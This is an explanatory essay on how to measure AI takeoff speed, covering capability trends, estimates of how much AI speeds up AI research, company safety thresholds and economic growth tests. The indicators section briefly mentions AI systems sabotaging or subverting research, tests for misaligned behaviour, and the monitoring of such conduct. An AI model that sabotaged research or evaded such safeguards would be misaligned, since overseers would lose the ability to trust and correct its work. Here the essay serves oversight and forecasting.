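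A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, even when it predicts badly. Epoch therefore fitted each curve to only the early data and measured how far the curve's predictions were from the scores over the next six months. It then added one more data point and repeated this until the data ran out.

Across the ECI, the METR horizon and the mathematics index, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted scores best, and a single line did worse on all three. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their scores rose about two to three times as fast as those of other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, and there was no sign of acceleration.

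Epoch's explanation is that when reasoning models arrived, companies also began to use much more computing power while a model was answering and to train models more heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their training on such conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real acceleration there.

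Two straight lines mean that progress sped up once and then held its new pace. This is weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion than a pace that keeps rising. On each measure, though, some of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so the data up to April 2026 do not rule out continuing acceleration.

### Why the vertical axis matters

Epoch took the logarithm of METR's time horizons but not of the ECI. Acceleration therefore meant a larger gain in points per year on the ECI and a shorter doubling time for the horizons.

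*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that the choice of scale can determine whether growth looks exponential or linear. If a measure of intelligence grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, yet both measures rank all AI systems in the same order. Ord gives the example of chess programs. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so when a program's rating rises steadily, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. People often call this progress linear because the ratings rise linearly.

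The same record can show acceleration on one scale and a slowdown on the other. Suppose a model's horizon is 1 hour in the first year, then 4, 9, 16 and 25 hours in the next four years. The yearly gains grow when measured in hours (3, 5, 7 and 9) but shrink when measured in doublings (2, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6).

General capability has no natural scale, which is an objection to choosing one scale as the right one and ignoring the others. Time horizons are measured in minutes or hours, which are units of time, not ability. If capability were proportional to the horizon in minutes, the step from OpenAI's o3 (121 minutes, April 2025) to Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes) would have added about 1.6 times as much capability in seven months as all AI progress up to o3. Hardly anyone believes that. A logarithmic scale gives more sensible answers, but that doesn't prove that each doubling of the horizon is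 an equal step in ability.

Nguyen and Fithian found evidence that the steps are unequal. METR had assumed that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship, and their model better predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

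Ord gives the best reply to the objection. He calls two measures "similar" if, whenever one grows without limit, the other does too. *A* and its logarithm are similar, so if one reaches infinity at a finite date, the other reaches it on the same date. A forecaster's choice between similar measures therefore doesn't affect whether growth is explosive in this strict sense, though it can affect whether growth is faster than exponential.

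The reply is more useful for theory than for reading charts, because no finite set of scores can show that a curve will go to infinity. It also covers only similar measures, so it doesn't apply to comparisons between a percentage score, which cannot exceed 100, and a time horizon, which has no upper limit. An infinite METR horizon would mean that an AI completes tasks like those in the suite with perfect reliability, however long they are. Ord notes that such an AI could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning on the job.

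Sudden breaks also survive a change of scale better than gradual acceleration does. If a score starts to rise three times as fast overnight, so does its logarithm, because taking the logarithm, like any other smooth rescaling, multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same number. Epoch's 2024 break is therefore harder to dismiss as an artifact of the chosen scale than a gradually steepening curve would be.

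A bend in the scale itself can still produce a false break. GPT-4o had a horizon of five or six minutes in METR's tests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had one of about an hour. So leading models crossed Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch around the time of Epoch's break, and the horizon would have grown unusually fast then even if ability had risen steadily. But the flat stretch can't explain the later growth, which happened entirely above it. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a horizon more than five times as long, a doubling about every 3.7 months.

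### When models outgrow the tests

A test stops measuring the best models once they can do nearly everything in it. The January 2026 suite had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. In March 2026, Cotra wrote in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that her colleagues at METR might struggle to build tasks long enough to measure AI through the end of the year. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

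Estimates become imprecise well before that point. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The top of that range is more than four times the bottom, which is over eight months of progress at a four-month doubling time. A new model that lands far above the trend may be a breakthrough or may have succeeded by chance on a few long tasks.

Saturation can also hide an acceleration. If models start to improve faster just as they begin to pass nearly every task, their scores still level off.

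The remedy is to add longer tasks, but four human attempts at a week-long task take up to four weeks of skilled work. Faisal reports that most of the human times in METR's November suite are estimates. The chart can now reach a working week, but it is less certain that its units match the time people really take.

### When two measures share a flaw

The ECI, the METR horizon and the mathematics index all show the 2024 break, but they are not independent evidence for it. The mathematics index and the ECI share benchmarks such as FrontierMath. All three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, so a training method that helps with those subjects will raise them all.

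Changes in the tests could also have contributed to the break. Many benchmarks released since the start of 2024 test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. If an index adds more and more of these benchmarks, its measure of general capability shifts towards the strengths of the newest models, and their lead over older models looks larger. WeirdML is a single benchmark, so its mix of subjects did not shift in this way. It shows no break, which fits this explanation about as well as it fits Epoch's.

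A forecaster could separate the two by running old and new models on a fixed set of tasks under the same conditions, ideally with tasks from outside programming and mathematics. Few benchmarks allow this, because a test on which a 2022 model can score above zero is usually too easy for a 2026 model. Epoch calls this the main limitation of its own analysis.

### Tasks that need judgement

Nearly all of these benchmarks consist of tasks with answers that a program can check, so they are easy to run thousands of times. Similar tasks are also ideal for reinforcement learning, which needs a quick and reliable signal of success. AI therefore tends to improve fastest on the kind of work that is easiest to measure, and a trend from such tasks probably overstates how fast AI improves at everything else.

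METR found similar exponential trends in time horizons in several other domains, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. It also found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons measured on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than the benchmark trend implies.

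The November update by Kinniment and colleagues addressed the problem by including tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR to use in its research. METR's staff rated the designs and, according to Newsroom America, found none useful. In another, models scored the quality of philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The models are improving at this work too. A year earlier, METR had rated their evaluation designs "clearly below the bar". It now rates newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", though that bar is evidently lower than being good enough to use. These ratings rank the models, but they can't be used to calculate a doubling time because the gap between "clearly below" and "borderline above" isn't quantified. The update also contains few such tasks, and Matt Putz, one of its contributors, expects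 trends on work that is hard to check to remain difficult to establish.

This is a large gap for a takeoff forecast, because choosing which research to pursue requires judgement that may take months to prove right or wrong. AI's horizon on checkable tasks could keep doubling while people still have to make those choices. AI could also become good at these choices without any visible change in the trend.

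### From a doubling time to takeoff speed

A constant doubling time means rapid growth without acceleration. Suppose the 50% horizon is now 40 hours, one working week, and continues to double every 3.6 months. It would reach about 400 hours after one year and 4,000 hours, or two working years of labor, after two years. This forecast follows the existing trend, so a definition of fast takeoff that requires a break from the trend would classify it as slow, even though the horizon would grow a hundredfold in two years.

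A milestone interval also needs a threshold. If that is a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow 50-fold, which takes 5.6 doublings:

| Doubling time | Time from a 40-hour to a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 40 months |
| 4 months | 23 months |
| 3.6 months | 20 months |

We can't tell from the trend whether 2,000 hours is the right threshold. That depends on what an AI with that horizon could do outside the test suite, and on whether the remaining work requires abilities the suite doesn't test.

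Evidence of an intelligence explosion would have to include a shrinking doubling time, but a moderate change would take a long time to detect. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 3, yearly growth would rise from 10-fold to 16-fold, but after six months the horizon would be only about 26% longer than on the old trend. An error of a factor of 2.3 in one model's horizon could hide the difference for almost two years, although a trend line through many models could reveal it sooner.

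## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Capability scores can take a year or more to reveal a moderate acceleration. Many forecasters therefore watch how far AI has taken over the work of improving AI, which would cause such an acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that measures of how much AI speeds up a company's staff are among the best signs of how close AI is to automating its own development.

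An intelligence explosion should be visible inside AI companies before it is visible in the economy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that greater intelligence can't shorten the decades it takes to learn a drug's long-term effects or bring an election forward, so most people would feel the change only as fast as such processes allow. Companies can also use a new model in their own research before anyone outside gets access. But the best data are private, and companies choose what to publish.

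### Four quantities that people call a speed-up

A claim that AI has made a laboratory "four times as productive" could refer to any of these:

- Code produced is the amount of code each person adds to the company's software.
- Labour speed-up is how much faster the staff would have to work, with no AI, to be as productive as they are with it. At a labour speed-up of 4, the company would be equally happy to give up AI if everyone did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.
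- Research output is the rate at which the company finds better algorithms and training methods. It depends on computing power for experiments as well as on people.
- Research pace, the speed of AI progress relative to an earlier period, depends on research output and on how quickly the company scales up the computing power used for training.

Here is one set of numbers for all four. It starts from Anthropic's published figure for code and applies two simple models, one from Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, and one from Greenblatt:

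| Quantity | Multiple of the old level | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Code produced | 8 | Anthropic's figure for the second quarter of 2026 |
| Labour speed-up | 2.8 | 8^0.5 (Kwa) |
| Research output | 1.8 | 2.8^0.55 (Greenblatt) |
| Research pace | 1.5 | ⅔ × 1.8 + ⅓ (Greenblatt) |

A press officer could honestly cite the figure of 8, and a sceptic could honestly cite 1.5. Each step of the calculation is disputable, and the first is the least certain.

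### When coding stops being the slow part

Suppose a research project takes ten days, five for coding and five for everything else, such as choosing the experiment and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding instantaneous and changes nothing else, the project still takes five days, so faster coding alone can at most double the project's speed.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If coding takes up a share *b* of the work and AI makes it *g* times as fast, the whole job goes 1/((1 − *b*) + *b*/*g*) times as fast:

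| Coding speed-up | Overall, if coding is 50% of the work | Overall, if coding is 80% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Instantaneous | 2 | 5 |

Going from a tenfold to a hundredfold coding speed-up adds little in the middle column. Anthropic has already run into this problem. As its staff produced more code, human review became a bottleneck. Its employees also come up with far more new ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

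Further gains then depend on whether AI can do the other work too. Anthropic tested this on 129 research sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed its models the session up to that point and asked for the next step, and another copy of Claude judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. The judge preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the human choice left room for improvement. On 127 other moments, when the person had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The trend is evidence that AI's research judgement is improving, but the test doesn't show that AI generally chooses better than researchers.

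### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reports that the amount of code merged per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024 and then climbed. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much as in 2024, and as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged. The article's introduction instead gives the baseline as 2021–2025, which would include a year of growth. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

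If coding is half of the work and a strict bottleneck applies, the eightfold figure should be impossible. Researchers who could code instantly would have time to do twice as much of their other work, which would need only twice as much code. So either researchers can substitute extra code for other work, for instance by trying five ideas rather than thinking hard about which one to try, or much of the new code contributes little to research.

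Kwa's main calculation is based on the first view. It uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula that raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If coding made up half of the work before AI, research value is code^0.5 × other work^0.5. When code grows eightfold and other work stays the same, each researcher becomes √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

The answer barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work than this formula assumes:

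| Ease of substitution (1 is Cobb-Douglas) | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Labour speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time to that other work, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI makes coding enormously faster. They need less help per hour if code is a good substitute, because they then spend most of their day coding. The two effects nearly cancel because 8 is close to *e*² (about 7.4), where a small change in substitutability has almost no effect on the estimate. A company reporting a 50-fold increase in code would get a much less stable estimate.

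The quality of the code is a bigger problem for the estimate. AI may use more lines to do the same job, and researchers may build things they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as a web page to display one experiment. Kwa's rough central figure is that AI code is 1.83 times as long as human code, which would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. He also allows for AI helping more with routine code than with important code, and gets a labour speed-up of about 1.8 to 2.1. If half of the remaining code were also worthless, the simple formula would give only about 1.5.

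Kwa's own estimate is a speedup of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone, but others at METR disagree with the modelling. His figure leaves out any help AI gives with the other half of the work, so it could also be too low. If AI made that half 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Greenblatt converts a labour speed-up into research pace in two steps. First he raises it to the power 0.55, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments and AI assistance doesn't give them more of it. He then assumes that better algorithms account for about two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest. A labour speed-up of 4 therefore multiplies research output by about 2.15 and research pace by about 1.75. Doubling the pace requires 2.5 times the research output, which takes a labour speed-up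 of about 5.3.

The result depends heavily on the exponent. Greenblatt considers values of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible:

| Exponent on labour | Labour speed-up needed to double research pace |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 21 |

Kwa cites the same exponent of 0.55 but says that a labour speed-up of only about 3.5 would be enough. The estimates differ because Kwa calculates the speed-up needed to double research output, while Greenblatt calculates the speed-up needed to double the pace of AI progress. Part of that progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. Cotra uses slightly different assumptions and gets a range of 4 to 9, and Greenblatt understands the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8.

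Anthropic's requirement was much higher. In April 2026, the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview reported a staff survey with a typical productivity gain of fourfold. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress this way would take a gain roughly ten times as large, about 40-fold. Greenblatt was very sceptical. In his formula, a 40-fold labour speed-up would make AI progress more than five times as fast. For it to only double the pace, the exponent on labour would have to be about 0.25. Computing power for experiments could be that much of a constraint, but Anthropic had not published a model showing this. Greenblatt also raises the possibility that the survey's "4" wasn't a labour speed-up.

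His own guess for the labour speed-up at the time was about 1.55, which his formula converts to a research pace of about 1.2. If he had believed the figure of 4, he would have cut his median estimate of the time until an Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's first milestone, from four years to about 1.3 years. He would have done so mainly because such a speed-up would mean that AI was already more capable than he had thought, and secondarily because it would make future progress faster.

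All these conversions apply to a single moment. Cotra adds that discoveries become harder to find as research advances, so the labour speed-up has to keep rising to maintain a doubled pace.

### Why self-reported gains mislead

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. Afterwards the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower.

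The trial also shows that code volume is a poor measure of speed. According to Kwa, ten developers who had completed tasks both with and without AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on the tasks where they could use it, even though work was slower with AI.

The slowdown result is now out of date because it came from early-2025 tools. Kwa attributes part of the misjudgement to inexperience with AI. METR later found that it could no longer run this kind of trial because developers were so attached to AI. Those who refuse to work without AI stay out of the trial or hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, so the trial would underestimate the gain. Participants in a METR survey reported an average speed-up of around twofold, which makes a real gain likely, but this is again a self-report.

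The gap between perception and measurement still matters, because surveys are the main public evidence from inside the companies. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. If its staff overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, as the developers in the trial did, the true figure would be about 2.7 times. That is close to Kwa's estimate from code volume, but nobody knows whether the same correction applies. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, citing the sample size, the coarse questions, their framing, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

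Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Greenblatt distinguishes labour speed-up from how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. Suppose an engineer spends four days on work that AI doesn't help with and one day supervising an AI through a clean-up job that would take 96 days by hand. Redoing that week without AI would take 100 working days, an apparent 20-fold speed-up. But if the clean-up was worth no more than an ordinary day's work, the company has gained nothing. Anthropic reports a real case from April 2026, when Claude made over 800 fixes that nobody would otherwise have made. The supervising engineer thought they would have taken a person four years. The March poll covered only the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, in an attempt to avoid this problem.

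A labour speed-up also differs from having more staff. Ten researchers get less done in a day than one researcher working ten times as fast, because they have to coordinate and can't start a task that depends on work a colleague hasn't finished. Survey respondents should therefore give a larger number when asked how many extra colleagues AI is worth than when asked how much it speeds up their work.

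### The thresholds companies have written down

Several AI companies have stated in advance how much acceleration would call for stronger precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, gives two ways to cross its threshold. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

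1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations.
2. It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that the trend would probably lead to still faster progress.

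The policy explains "double" with an example. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, together they improve AI by a factor of 9. Doubling the pace means making two years of this progress in one, which is a factor of 81. If compute still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to increase 27-fold. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year, which requires a labour speed-up of about 7 using Greenblatt's exponent.

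The July revision of Anthropic's policy settled how to treat cases where AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down. Suppose the fastest earlier rate was 10 points a year on some capability score. Computing power then becomes scarce, so progress without AI would fall to 6 points a year, but AI raises it to 12. AI has doubled the rate of progress, but the new rate is only 1.2 times the earlier record, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. It reasons that the slowdown might continue to cancel the gains from AI. This makes sense for detecting an intelligence explosion, but the policy would miss a large AI contribution that could show up suddenly if the shortage ended.

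The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its "Critical" level for AI self-improvement at fully automated AI research. One sign would be a model that, for several months, produced generational improvements in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. A lower level, "High", was equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The criterion in the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was whether AI had substantially accelerated progress from 2020–2024 rates, for example by doubling it. Both frameworks may have changed since, given that Anthropic reworded its own threshold in April and July 2026.

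| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research pace required | 2 | 5 | "Substantially" faster, for example 2 |
| Baseline | Expected rate without AI, and fastest sustained rate without it | 2024 | 2020–2024 |
| How long it must last | Not stated | Several months | Not stated |
| Role of AI | Plausibly a substantial cause | The model causes the improvement | AI use causes the acceleration |

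These differences can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a capability score rose by 5 points a year from 2020 to 2023 and by 10 points in 2024, and now rises by 18 points a year with AI's help. The current pace is three times the 2020–2024 average of 6 points, which exceeds Google DeepMind's example. But it is only 1.8 times the 2024 rate, far below OpenAI's factor of 5. It also falls short of Anthropic's requirement if the company treats the 10-point rate as its fastest sustained one.

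The hardest part to check is how much of a speed-up AI caused, because nobody can observe how fast the same company would have moved without it. Kwa also objects to thresholds that count only AI's contribution, because research could speed up a lot before crossing them. If experiment compute grew eightfold in two years while the labour speed-up reached 3.5, his formula would make research about five times as fast, before allowing for discoveries getting harder. AI labour would account for only a factor of two, so its contribution would be just about to cross the threshold.

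During 2026, Anthropic described itself as getting closer to its threshold. In April it said it was well short of a sustained doubling caused by AI. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), it said that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that about six weeks later Anthropic estimated the speedup to be at least 1.5 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold, based on METR's wider investigation of Anthropic that autumn.

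### A forecast of threefold acceleration

Before companies published much of this evidence, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, asked 18 people how likely an even larger acceleration was. Eight were experts with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions.

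The study measured progress in effective compute, which combines larger training runs and better algorithms in one number. The growth in effective compute from an old model to a new one is how many times more computing power developers would have needed to match the new model using algorithms from the old model's time, with about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. If the new model used twice the compute and its algorithms needed half as much for the same result, effective compute grew fourfold.

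The main question was whether effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023. Growth that fast would be a research pace of 3. If effective compute grew ninefold a year in the baseline period, it would have to grow 729-fold a year to qualify.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' rose only to 20.5%. Supposing that AI had succeeded at day-long research tasks changed neither group's forecasts much, partly because many already expected this by 2027. The experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters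 remained much more sceptical.

The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when the forecasters supposed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. A forecast of research pace therefore can't replace a forecast of what happens in the wider world, even when people agree on the pace.

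The medians are fragile because there were 18 participants, and some of them differed by several orders of magnitude on the same question. The measure is also hard to apply to large gaps, because nobody will train a 2018-style model with hundreds of thousands of times the compute to see how good it gets. METR dealt with this by imagining a panel of experts that would judge when two models had the same economic value. The main question also had no test of what caused the progress, so an enormous increase in computing power could have satisfied it without any automation of research.

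### Indicators for tracking automation

A forecaster outside the companies needs figures that they could report regularly. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14:

| Source | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI scores on research tasks; results of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks; how often safeguards catch an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in compute needed for a given score |
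| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Company records | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; how the company divides its compute among activities; compute as a share of research spending; what AI may do without human approval |

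The fall in compute needed to reach a given score comes closest to measuring research output. If a company can reach last year's score with half the compute, its efficiency has doubled. But this measure doesn't separate gains caused by AI from other gains, and it can improve even when the best achievable score doesn't.

Data on how researchers spend their time would help with the bottleneck calculation. In Kwa's model, two companies that both produce eight times as much as before are in very different positions if staff at one have gone from spending half their time on code to spending a sixth, while staff at the other now do little besides code. Chan and colleagues suggest software that sorts on-screen activity into categories, but it would miss thinking done away from the computer, and employees may object to being tracked.

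Headcount is harder to interpret. A company that has automated its research might need fewer researchers. But just before full automation, the people who do the work AI still can't do may become more valuable, so the company could hire more of them. A rising headcount therefore would not rule out an approaching intelligence explosion.

Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Outsiders can start by estimating headcount and computing power use from public sources. Several of the indicators would also show whether people are keeping up with the research they are supposed to oversee. Chan and colleagues would be seriously concerned if AI took part in more of a company's high-stakes decisions while defects in its work became more common. This could happen well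 before research pace reached 2.

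## Using economic growth and physical technology as the test

Economic output shows how much AI has changed the world beyond the AI systems and companies that capability scores and research pace describe. Governments have measured output for decades, and an AI company can't raise it by training a model on the test questions, as it can with a capability score. World output, also called gross world product, is the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation.

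### Christiano's doubling test

Under Christiano's 2018 test, takeoff is slow only if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins, so the two periods can't overlap.

Doubling in four years takes average growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a summary by Davidson, puts world growth since 1900 at about 3% a year, which means a doubling about every 23 years. The test is therefore whether the economy spends some time growing at an intermediate rate. If growth rises from 3% to 20%, stays there for four years and then jumps to 100%, takeoff is slow. If growth goes from 3% to 100% within two years, takeoff is fast. A forecaster also has to decide how to treat a world in which output doubles in four years but never in one.

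Christiano meant the ratio to hold at other speeds too, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling and so on. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for exceptions, meaning times when the economy doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled in four times as many. It found two:

- Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, and had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years.
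- Output doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years.

The Industrial Revolution is not on the list, so a fast takeoff by this test would be a sharper break than anything in about 5,000 years. The estimates for those early millennia are sparse, though, so a doubling that took 300 years could look like one that took 1,000. Growth after 1300 also came close to meeting the test. Output doubled in 300 years, but it had fallen over the previous two centuries, so part of that growth was recovery.

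### Where the boundary falls in a simple model

The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could develop gradually and still barely affect output until it was about to transform everything. In a reply, Christiano worked out how fast AI would have to grow for that to happen. His model treats AI as a perfect substitute for people, so total output is simply human output plus AI output:

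1. Let human output stay at 1, and let AI output be *a*, which multiplies by *g* every year.
2. Total output is 1 + *a* now and 1 + *ga* a year later. It exactly doubles over that year if 1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), which gives *a* = 1/(*g* − 2).
3. When the first one-year doubling begins, total output is therefore 1 + 1/(*g* − 2), or (*g* − 1)/(*g* − 2).
4. Four years earlier, AI output was smaller by a factor of *g*⁴, which is 81 if *g* is 3, so total output was very close to 1. Output has doubled since then only if (*g* − 1)/(*g* − 2) is at least 2, which means that *g* is at most 3.

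Here is total output when AI output grows threefold and tenfold a year:

| Time relative to the start of the first one-year doubling | *g* = 3 | *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years before | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 2 years before | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| 1 year before | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Start | 2.00 | 1.13 |
| 1 year after | 4.00 | 2.25 |

If AI output triples each year, total output roughly doubles in four years and then doubles again in one, which puts takeoff on the boundary between slow and fast. If AI output grows tenfold each year, total output has risen by only an eighth when the one-year doubling begins, so takeoff is clearly fast. There is also less warning in the second case. AI output passes 1% of human output about 13 months before the one-year doubling begins, compared with about four years in the first case.

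Counting the small output AI had four years earlier lowers the limit on *g* to 2.97. If human output also grows by 3% a year, the limit rises to about 3.2. When *g* is 2 or less, total output never doubles within a year.

Christiano thought AI output was already growing more than threefold a year, which in this model means a fast takeoff. He raised his probability of a takeoff that counts as fast under this test from 30% to 40–50%. He didn't go higher because the model leaves out several things that would slow takeoff. For instance, computers and training runs are harder to multiply than AI workers, and part of AI's recent growth came from rising investment, which can't keep rising at the same rate.

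The most important omission is probably complementarity, which means that people and AI produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone. Suppose total output is (√*H* + √*A*)², where *H* and *A* are what people and AI would produce separately. If each would produce one unit alone, they produce four together instead of two. With this formula, AI output could grow 5.6-fold a year and takeoff would still be slow. Christiano saw perhaps a 30% chance that one source of complementarity, AI's difficulty with long tasks, would by itself make takeoff clearly slow. A commenter replied that complementarity was low enough to ignore, but agreed that slow takeoff would be likely if it were not.

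Other omissions could make takeoff faster. If most AI systems work on improving AI, progress could speed up once they match millions of people, long before they match the billions in the world's workforce.

Christiano put almost all of his higher probability on futures close to the boundary, and his probability for the most abrupt scenarios had fallen below 10%. The higher probability therefore does not mean he had come to expect a sudden jump.

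The result of the test also depends on when takeoff happens. If the first one-year doubling begins in January 2031, takeoff is slow only if output grows by an average of 19% a year over the four years from January 2027. If it begins in January 2029, the four years started in January 2025. After two years of 3% growth, output would have to rise by 37% in each of 2027 and 2028. People who expect superintelligence to transform the economy within a couple of years will therefore almost always forecast a fast takeoff by this test, however smoothly they expect AI to improve.

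### Thresholds for explosive growth

A simpler approach is to name a growth rate. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, which would double output about every 2.6 years. Cotra's earlier work for Open Philanthropy defines "transformative" AI as AI that drives growth of about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate.

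An economy recovering from a disaster could meet a growth threshold without any help from AI. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) avoids this by requiring output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. If a war cuts output from 100 to 70 and it recovers to 95 the next year, output has grown by 36% but is still far below the required 130.

A tenfold rise in the growth rate is a less stable threshold because it depends on the baseline. It means 30% growth if the economy has been growing by 3%, but 20% if it has been growing by 2%. One version of Cotra's definition assumes that people use the AI everywhere it would be profitable. This removes the effect of slow adoption, but nobody can then read the result from official statistics.

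In Christiano's model, the choice among these thresholds changes the date by at most two years. With threefold AI growth, the first year of 20% growth begins two years before the first one-year doubling, and the first year of 30% growth begins 19 months before. With tenfold growth, the gaps are about nine and seven months. So people who disagree about explosive growth mostly disagree about whether growth will accelerate at all.

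None of these thresholds measures takeoff speed by itself, since an economy could take 60 years to reach 30% growth. A forecaster can fix this by adding a starting point, such as the first year of 6% growth. In the same model, the interval from 6% to 30% lasts about 19 months with threefold growth and less than nine months with tenfold growth.

### Extrapolating AI revenue

AI companies' revenue shows how much customers will pay for AI, and it is available long before AI visibly affects total output. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* starts from revenue of about $20 billion at the end of 2025, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. The forecasters give this method some weight, but they note that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off and that it is unclear what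 revenue would correspond to AGI.

The date when revenue would reach $100 trillion is sensitive to the growth rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that revenue at the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Starting from the same $20 billion, revenue would reach $100 trillion in 2033 if it grew 3.2-fold a year, or in early 2030 if it grew eightfold a year.

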